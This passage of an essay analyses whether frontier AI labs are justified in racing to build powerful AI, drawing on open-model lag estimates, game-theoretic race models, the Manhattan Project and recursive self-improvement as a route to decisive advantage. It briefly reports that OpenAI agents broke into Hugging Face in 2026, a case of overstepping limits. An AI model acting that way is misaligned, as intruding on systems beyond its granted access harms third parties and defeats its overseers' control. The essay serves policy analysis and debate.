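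Anthropic may still have been right to join the race, because it might lower the danger if it is more careful than its rivals. But some of its rivals' present speed is a response to Anthropic, so the company can't assume they would have moved this fast without it. A board that wants an honest estimate should ask what OpenAI would have built, and when, if the only pressure had come from Google.

### How far behind the others are

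The easiest rivals to measure are those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares them with closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. He measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

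Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, separates public tests, whose questions developers can study, from private ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model (Chinese), December 2026 | 3 months |
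| Raschka | Best American open model, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Most capable open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on private tests | 8–10 months |

The wider gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate how good the trailing models are, perhaps because developers tune their models to familiar questions. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The best Chinese open model therefore probably trails the best American systems by more than three months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would narrow the gap.

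Even on the longest of these estimates, several developers are within a year of the frontier. This is strong evidence that no single lab could prevent today's level of capability from existing by dropping out of the race. For that level of capability, the premise that someone else would build it anyway is much better supported than the fear of a German bomb ever was.

But every figure in the table describes developers who had a leader to follow. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Exactly 130 days earlier, in September 2024, OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answered. DeepSeek matched it quickly, which supports the labs' premise. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked and was worth a large investment, and nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken without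 that demonstration.

### Ideas that are in the air

Inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, and the labs can point to a recent example. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement in December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If either company had not existed, the other would still have found weaknesses of this kind.

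The example has limits. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the dates, so outsiders can't tell whether one was a week or several months behind the other. The companies also aren't fully independent, since they train similar systems and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

More importantly, the discovery supports the premise for each company alone but not for the two together. Anthropic can say that OpenAI would have got there anyway, and OpenAI can say the same of Anthropic. But the joint statement gives no evidence about how soon a third developer could have done it if both had stopped. Two competitors who each justify their work by pointing to the other have a reason to negotiate as well as to hurry.

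The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is a good one for cryptography, because the weaknesses had always existed and finding them early gives defenders time to switch to newer standards. It is a weaker defence of building more capable models, because a model can create a new danger.

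The history of the bomb also weakens the idea that a discovery must come soon after its ingredients are published. By May 1939, French physicists had filed a patent with some of the basic ideas for a bomb, though they had not grasped the need for enriched uranium. Two years later, an American committee was still writing about bombs that used slow neutrons, the wrong kind, even though American scientists had attended British meetings on the subject. Frisch and Peierls started the British effort with a few days' work on a calculation in Birmingham. Heisenberg's colleagues were capable of the same calculation but apparently never made it.

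*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), an essay on the Windows on Theory blog, argues that even if the bomb was inevitable, building it was not just a matter of "engineering details". The Manhattan Project met many unexpected obstacles and overcame them because it had gathered so many talented people in one place.

Frontier AI has a similar history. Anyone could read Google's transformer paper in 2017, but a small team at OpenAI, led by Alec Radford, used the design to train the first GPT model the following year. Without them, someone else might have done it a month later, or several years later. Some critics guess that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later. Nobody can verify that figure, but it is no more speculative than the claim that their stopping would make no difference.

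"Inevitable" can mean that somebody else will eventually build a technology or that they will build it about as soon as the lab would. The first claim is much easier to believe, but a lab that says it has to hurry needs the second. A delay of several years could be very valuable if researchers used it to solve alignment or governments used it to agree on rules.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Governments usually make the claim about China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by Curi and colleagues). He had told the Economic Club of New York in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

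Part of this is well founded. China has capable developers, and the best downloadable model is Chinese. If every American lab closed tomorrow, Chinese companies would still have their researchers, their computers and everything that others have published, so it would be foolish to expect them all to stop as well.

Chinese developers might not keep the same pace without American labs to follow. They partly follow them now, as the timing of DeepSeek-R1 suggests. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' output in training. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, American labs were supplying a rival with training material as well as ideas. A developer that can stay three months behind a leader may become much slower when it has to lead, or it may have learned enough by now to do so, and we can't tell which from the gap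 alone.

Bessent's prediction also concerns how China would respond to an American pause, which no one has tried. His own remarks suggest that Chinese policy is not fixed. Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026) reports that he said in the June speech that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. The two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI after Donald Trump's visit to China in May. By October Bessent had conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). A lead may help to bring China into negotiations, but then the sensible next step is to find out what China would accept.

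American officials should be especially careful about inferring China's intentions from its abilities, because the Allies made that mistake about Germany. Chinese models are public, so a rival programme certainly exists, but its purpose is less clear. A Chinese company that sells cheap, useful models is a commercial rival, but it may not be racing towards recursive self-improvement, which the American labs say they fear most.

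The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), drawing lessons from the atomic bomb for later technologies, hoped that they would not set off a similar arms race, since they were not weapons and the world was not on the brink of total war. Bessent, however, describes AI as such a race. A lab that repeats his language should explain what it knows about Chinese plans that would justify the comparison.

Even if Bessent is right, he was speaking for a country. If one American lab left the race, the others would still be competing with China.

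### What would show the premise to be false

A director or legislator can ask a lab for the following evidence. Any of these findings would seriously weaken the lab's claim that someone else would build the technology anyway, or nearly as soon.

- The lab cannot name the rival that would take its place, or give a rough date by which that rival would reach the same level.
- The rival is working on something different from the system the lab fears, as the German physicists were when they worked on a reactor.
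- The rival's main advances regularly follow the lab's own releases and depend on its published methods, its former staff or its models' output.
- Nobody else was seriously pursuing an important approach until the lab showed that it worked.
- Competitors did not fill the gap when the lab held back. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its directors could ask what rivals did with that time.
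- The rival has offered to slow down if this lab does, on terms that outsiders could check, and the lab has not taken up the offer.
- The lab's estimate of its rivals dates from its founding, and nobody whose pay is independent of the answer has reviewed it since.
- The lab's leaders cannot say what they would do differently if they learned tomorrow that their main rival had stopped.

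## Work out whether joining the race lowers the total risk

A lab can make a catastrophe more likely by joining the race, even if it is right that someone else would build the technology and that it is more careful than its rivals. One more well-funded competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. To find out whether its care outweighs the haste it causes, the lab has to compare the risk if it takes part with the risk if it stays out, which requires five numbers.

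- **a** is the risk of catastrophe if another lab builds the decisive system first.
- **b** is the risk if this lab builds it first.
- **q** is the chance that joining makes this lab first.
- **i** is the amount by which this lab's safety research and advocacy cut the risk from the others.
- **d** is the risk that its entry adds through haste.

If the lab stays out, another lab will be first and the risk is a. If it joins, there is a chance q that it wins, with risk b, and a chance 1 − q that another lab wins, with the reduced risk a − i. Haste adds d in both cases, so the total risk is

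qb + (1 − q)(a − i) + d.

This is smaller than a only if

**q(a − b) + (1 − q)i > d.**

Joining the race lowers the total risk only if the safety benefits are larger than the harm from rushing. To estimate those benefits, the lab multiplies its chance of winning by how much safer it would be than its rivals. It then multiplies the chance that a rival wins by how much it would improve that rival's safety, and adds the two results.

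Suppose a lab estimates the risk at 20% if a rival wins the race and 12% if it wins itself. It expects to have a 30% chance of winning and to cut its rivals' risk by one percentage point. Its entry would then lower the total risk by 2.4 points because it might replace a more dangerous winner, and by 0.7 because its rivals would be safer when they won, for a reduction of 3.1 points. If its entry also adds 2 points through haste, the total risk falls from 20% to 18.9%, but if haste adds 5 points, the total rises to 21.9%.

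These figures are invented, but they show that small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. If the lab's own risk were 16% instead of 12%, the gain would shrink to 1.9 points and the lab would fail the test even with the lower figure for haste. With the higher figure, even a lab as safe as it claims would need a 57% chance of winning to justify joining.

A lab can also pass the test while helping to build something with an 18.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. That risk is lower than 20% but could still be unacceptable. If the catastrophe killed everyone, 18.9% would amount to about 1.5 billion expected deaths. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could similarly come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems worse.

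### What the inequality takes for granted

The value of a should describe the lab that this one would displace, which may not be the most reckless one in the field. A lab will nearly always pass this test if it compares itself with the worst competitor it can think of. If the likely winner without this lab carries a 13% risk, this lab's advantage falls from eight percentage points to one, and the benefit of replacing that winner falls from 2.4 points to 0.3.

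The inequality also assumes that only the first builder can cause the catastrophe. That might be true if the winner could somehow keep everyone else safe afterwards. But if two labs build such systems and either could cause the disaster independently, risks of 20% and 12% combine to 29.6%. In that case, even a careful lab raises the total risk by building a second system.

The estimates also change with time. Most of the Manhattan Project's gain from finishing first disappeared once the Strasbourg papers showed that there was no German bomb to race against, but the downsides of rushing remained.

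A lab already at the frontier should compare staying with leaving. It can't undo the haste it has already caused, so d now covers only the haste it would add by staying. This can make staying look better than joining did, but it doesn't justify the original decision. The lab also has to redo the calculation whenever its lead, its rivals or its safety record changes.

### When every lab thinks it is the safest

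Suppose every developer actually carries an 18% risk and does nothing to make the others safer. One lab is already at work, and four groups of founders are considering whether to start their own. Each group thinks the other developers carry a 20% risk and its own lab would carry 12%. Each also estimates that it has a 30% chance of winning and that the added haste would raise the risk by 2 percentage points.

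Each group estimates that joining the race lowers the total risk by 2.4 points, because it might win in place of a less safe lab, and raises it by 2 points through added haste, so all four join in good conscience. But none is safer than the lab it might displace, so changing the winner doesn't lower the risk, and the added haste from all four raises it from 18% to 26%. If the groups published their estimates at the same time, someone who knew nothing about AI could see that something was wrong, because their chances of winning would add up to 120% and they could not all be the safest.

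*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who justify moving fast by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. In the paper's model, such a person has an extra incentive to launch first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. With the figures above, that difference is 8 percentage points. If launching a system costs 10 units and a catastrophe causes a loss of 125, the extra incentive is 10 units, which covers the launch cost, so the lab would launch even if the system had no commercial value.

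A lab that believes it is safer than its rivals has an extra reason to race. That reason grows with the size of the possible catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most have the strongest motive to hurry. The reasoning is sound if the lab really is safer, but a lab that is wrong about this will reason the same way and feel just as sure.

Tan connects the trap with the *unilateralist's curse*, a term that Nick Bostrom and colleagues introduced in 2016. The curse arises when several parties can each take a step that affects everybody, and each judges for itself whether the step would do good. Even if they all judge honestly, some will be too optimistic, and only one has to act for everybody to be affected. Suppose that founding another lab would do slightly more harm than good, and that any one group has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking the opposite. The chance that somebody founds the lab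 is then 20% with one group, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

The curse arises in this example even though nobody is vain or greedy, because the groups that judged correctly stayed out of the race and so had no effect. A founder who wants to avoid it should ask how many people with the same knowledge turned down the same opportunity, and should treat their restraint as evidence against joining. A director can similarly ask to compare the estimates of b and d from employees who left over safety with those from employees who stayed.

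### How much danger another competitor adds

Nobody has measured d. We do have formal models of races, which show what makes haste worse, though their numbers mean little outside the models.

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which runs from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

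When no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. (If the formula gives a negative number, the risk is zero.) With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to zero and 60%.

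Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if two bitter rivals can each see how capable the other is, because a team that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. This "curse of too much information" depends on the circumstances, but the risk is always lowest when teams have no such information.

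Labs have some control over enmity. A lab raises it by telling its staff and the government that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, and in this model more enmity makes everyone less careful, including that lab. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pressure on human participants who fell behind. If real developers react as they did, a careful newcomer that overtakes its rivals may make those rivals more dangerous.

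*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects powerful AI to leave it worse off. They do so because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

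*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability work. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the prizes.

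| Labs racing | Share of computing power on capability work | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The third lab adds 22 points of risk, far more than the 2 or 5 in the worked example, and a newcomer could hardly make up for that. Even if its own system carried no risk, a one-in-three chance of replacing a winner with a 53% risk would lower the total by less than 18 points. To offset the rest, it would also have to cut its rivals' risk by more than 6 points. This calculation mixes two models, since Gan treats the labs as identical, but it shows how easily haste can outweigh a safety advantage.

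Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls his figures illustrative. He also assumed that three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability work, then adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that result. So he can't use the model to prove that competition causes the present speed of AI development. It is more useful for showing why labs would go faster than is good for them as a group. If one of three labs delays for a month, it bears the full loss from the delay but counts only a third of the reduction in danger, and it also loses ground to the other two. In his main case, the reduction in danger needed for a racing lab to accept a month's delay is 33 times what would be needed under a rule binding all three labs.

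His results also bear on i, the good that a lab does its rivals. When safety research becomes more productive in his model, labs race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. A lab that counts on making others safer should therefore lower its estimate of i to account for the extra speed that its discoveries will encourage.

### Whether a high risk stops the race

The models differ on whether labs would stop out of self-interest if the danger were great enough, because they rest on different assumptions about what happens if a lab holds back.

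Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether rivals race. In his model, two rivals each decide whether to launch a powerful AI. The first to launch pays the cost of launching. If the system is safe, the first takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster. Each rival compares what it would get by leading with what it would get by following, and the expected harm from a disaster is the same either way, so it cancels out.

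Suppose launching costs 10 units, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 100 units of damage to each side. A rival will launch if the prize is worth more than 12.5, because above that value leading is better than following. But launching is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where both sides race even though the winner expects a net loss. If the damage to each side were 200, the lower threshold would stay at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 62.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without deterring either side.

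He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more it has to lose by attacking. In his AI race, holding back protects nobody because the rival will launch instead.

The model's result depends almost entirely on that last assumption. In the model, if one side doesn't launch, the other does, so there is no outcome in which neither launches. The rival's system also launches at the same moment and carries the same chance of disaster. This is the strongest form of the premise that someone else would build it anyway, and the evidence on real rivals supports only a weaker one. A lab that cites the suicide region to show that it has no choice is assuming most of what it needs to prove.

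In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), the two rival firms can slow down, watch each other and speed up again while safety knowledge steadily improves. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, and the danger grows the further it goes. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

In their model, whether the firms race depends on how the danger compares with the profit from outpacing safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival improves. If the danger, measured as a rate of disaster over time, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms always race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed for ever is no longer stable, because a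 leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In one of the paper's examples, g is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if they both went slowly, but a leader that slows for a while against a rival that won't slow at all earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

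The firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, since a firm that hides its best models can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out.

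The same two economists had published a different model in July, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which Jack Clark of Anthropic described in his newsletter (*Import AI 468*). In this model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger comes from developing more powerful systems, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop in time to avoid certain ruin. In one example, competition pushes the technology at most 15% further than a monopolist would take it, though the gap is wider in other examples.

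The outcome gets much worse when a firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms are certain to race until disaster strikes. At a middling level of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help at middling levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first.

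A rival can behave like the one in the model without being crazy. Someone who sincerely believes the danger is negligible, as Jensen Huang appears to, has no reason to stop either. So a lab that wants its competitors to slow down has to convince them that the danger is real, as well as that it will keep its own promises.

| Model | What happens if one developer holds back | Whether a high risk stops the race |
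|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival launches at the same risk | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down if the commitment is credible | Not if there are too many firms |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The rival sees it and can respond | Yes, if the risk is high enough and safety is within reach |
| *Racing to Ruin* | A rational rival stops once it finds out | Only with enough trust |
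| Gan | Rivals slow down part of the way | It slows the race but doesn't bring it to a safe pace |

Tan discusses another model, by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which rivals can settle into cooperation if the harm from a misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. He says the two models are compatible because theirs describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. But Fudenberg and Koh's model also starts with firms that are free to race, and those firms can still stop. The models differ in whether restraint makes anybody safer and whether the rival can see it and respond.

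Governments face the same disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries' choice between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The model has a separate term for the harm the winner does to the loser. The more a government fears domination by its rival, the higher the risk it will accept to avoid coming second. Bessent expressed nearly the strongest form of that fear when he said that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead.

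### Staying out, or slowing down together

The inequality compares joining with doing nothing, but people who decide not to build a frontier lab can still use their money, reputations and skills to reduce the danger in other ways. In the worked example with the lower figure for haste, joining cuts the total risk by 1.1 points. If the same people could cut it by more through research, lobbying and public warnings, staying out would be the better choice even though joining passes the test.

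OpenAI argued in its charter that advocacy would not be enough unless it was also at the cutting edge. The argument has some merit, since governments do consult the heads of frontier labs, and outside researchers may find it hard to study the newest models. But a lab that relies on it should estimate how much influence it would have at the frontier and how much it would have through advocacy alone. If a large AI company closed down, that would itself be a powerful warning, because nobody gives up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars for publicity. However, the warning would work only once, and the company would lose whatever influence it had over later decisions.

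A lab can also stay in business and slow down alone, but Gan emphasises that this achieves much less than a rule for everyone. When one of his three labs cuts its capability work almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the same rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

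Still, 18 points is a large reduction for one company to achieve, and most of it doesn't depend on how the rivals respond. If they had carried on as before, his formulas would give a risk of about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger had almost disappeared. This follows from his assumption that each lab can cause the catastrophe independently. If the risk depends only on who builds the technology first, a lab that slows down may just let someone worse build it.

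The models agree more closely on a verified slowdown, in which several developers slow down together and can check on one another. The usual argument for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description. It argues that racing encourages the opponent to race and sacrifices safety for speed, while international cooperation would carry much smaller risks and keep most of the benefits. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, also disputes the label and lets readers enter their own risk estimates.

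What a lab can reasonably promise depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would break an agreement even if it were sure that the others would keep it. If the danger is high enough, the race becomes an assurance problem, in which each developer would prefer to slow down if the others did too. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei described their own preferences this way. Amodei added, in remarks quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

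A lab that says this has more or less accepted that a verified slowdown would be better than the race. It can fairly argue that a verified slowdown isn't yet possible, but its own conduct affects whether it ever will be. The lab should therefore count the effort it puts into verification and binding rules when it works out the total risk. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to support developing the necessary tools.

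The industry has so far agreed to something narrower. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't change the incentive to race. Even if audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would again respond by speeding up.

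Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from the goal, since each can see that it has time. But near the end, a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the prize. With the figures used above for a disaster with a loss of 100, the loser would need at least 40% for the rivals to wait until launching was worth the risk to them jointly. That would be hard for a company's shareholders to accept, and even harder for two governments that distrust each other.

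### The benefits lost by delay

Some people would want to build AI quickly even if there were no rival. If it could cure diseases and make everyone richer, every year of delay would harm people it could have helped, and a developer with no competitors would still have to weigh that harm against the danger. Amodei gave these benefits as one of his reasons for building AI at all.

The models include a version of this, but they count only the developers' profits and leave out the patients whom a new drug would save. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist develops the technology up to a certain point because the extra profit is worth some risk. In Gan's model, labs that act together still value an early arrival and would accept a month's delay only if it cut the cumulative danger by at least a quarter of a percentage point.

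About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is an extravagant assumption, then during a year's delay 60 million people would die whom it could have saved. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. By this rough calculation, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than three quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

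This calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only postpone their benefits. Someone who cares mainly about people who are old or ill now may want more speed, since they could die before a slower programme finished. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would be extinction, and a smaller disaster would justify less delay.

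The strongest objection to waiting is that it reduces the risk only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safe. In Gan's model, if safety research teaches the labs nothing, slowing down makes matters worse, because they live with dangerous systems for longer. A lab that calls for more time should be able to say how it would use that time. A lab that refuses to wait should explain why another year of safety research would be worth less than three quarters of a point.

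Slowing capability work at the frontier also needn't take away the benefits of existing models. Doctors and scientists could keep using them, and a lab that trained fewer new models would have more computing power to serve its customers. A delay would hold back only the benefits that the next generation of models would add.

The argument from lost benefits applies equally to every developer, because patients gain as much from a drug that a rival's AI discovers as from one that this lab's AI discovers. It can therefore support fast development in general, but not a lab's claim that it must be first because it is safer. If entering the race makes powerful AI arrive sooner, the lab may count the earlier benefits as a gain, but it must also count the lost time for safety research in d. It can't claim both that AI would have come just as soon without it and that people would have died waiting.

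## Test whether being first would decide the outcome, and for whom

A lab that says it must be at the front when very powerful AI arrives is claiming that whoever first reaches a decisive level of the technology can shape what follows, and that this would be the lab itself rather than the government it answers to. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and its experience is the best historical evidence on how much a lead is worth. The experience of the people who built the bombs is evidence on who gets to use that lead.

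### Four years with the only bomb

The American monopoly was weaker than most people supposed at the time. Declassified figures show how slowly the stockpile grew.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | about 170 |

The United States invented the atomic bomb first, but it took years to gain the power that people imagined it already had. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and through 1948 only about 30 bombers, all from a single base in New Mexico, could carry them.

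Truman's government tried to use the American lead to establish international rules while the lead lasted. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, later the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed international ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. The committee doubted that inspectors could catch a government cheating in its own plants. But if an international authority owned every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material, the mere existence of a national plant would be a violation.

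On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, adding penalties for violators that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and inspection would come later. At the end of December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because it could not work without the Soviet Union.

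Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The American navy made matters worse by exploding two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. But Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so a more generous offer might also have failed.

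Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic lead before it ran out. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any other country that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

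Truman never adopted these proposals, and his military advisers gave him good reason to doubt that a strike would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also didn't know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were. Truman's advisers raised a moral objection too, writing in 1950 that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

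The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the American test. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their physicists copied the design. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet project, estimates that espionage saved them one to two years. Even without spies, the American monopoly would probably have ended by about 1951. Uranium was also in short supply, and the hundred tons or so that Soviet troops found in Germany may have saved another year. The Americans had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb could work, when they used one on Hiroshima.

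The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much it contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It reassured Western European governments and may have deterred a Soviet attack on them. Being first also left the United States with far more bombs than the Soviet Union for over a decade. But the American monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his hold on Eastern Europe, backing a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or blockading West Berlin for nearly a year. It also did not produce lasting rules or prevent a Soviet bomb.

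A defender of the Manhattan Project could reply that a Soviet monopoly would have been far worse. That is plausible, but the United States could have prevented a long Soviet monopoly without being first. If it had tested its own bomb in 1950, a Soviet monopoly that began in 1949 would have lasted about a year. Fear of a rival's monopoly is therefore a reason not to fall far behind, which is less demanding than winning.

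### Whether AI would give a bigger advantage

Amodei thinks a lead in AI could be worth much more. He imagines a "virtual country" of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

The leading developers are months apart at present, not three years. Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead in time into a long lead in capability. Suppose a lab reaches the point where AI does its research L months before its rival does, and its research then runs s times as fast as before. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made

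**L × s**

months of progress, measured at the old pace. A six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up would put the leader 60 months ahead, well past the three years in Amodei's comparison. If research only doubled in speed, the leader would be 12 months ahead. A lab with a three-month lead would need a twelvefold speed-up to get three years ahead.

Nobody knows what s will be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think it likely that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up across all technology. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's internal results give him "a strong expectation" that progress at the present speed could continue into recursive self-improvement. This is better evidence than the philosophers' forecast because he has seen the results,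 but outsiders can't check it, and he doesn't say how much faster research would become.

The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb design. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A stolen model would be even more useful than a stolen bomb design, because the thief could run it immediately on suitable computers, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium before it could build a bomb.

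Even if automated research puts the leader five years ahead in capability, a rival six months behind starts to cover the same ground once it automates its own research. The leader therefore has about six months to do something the rival can't later undo. It also needs factories to build the weapons its AI designs. The United States had a similar problem in 1947, when it had 13 bombs and could not have used them at short notice. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome some of the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could be safe from conquest even if it were hopelessly behind in AI.

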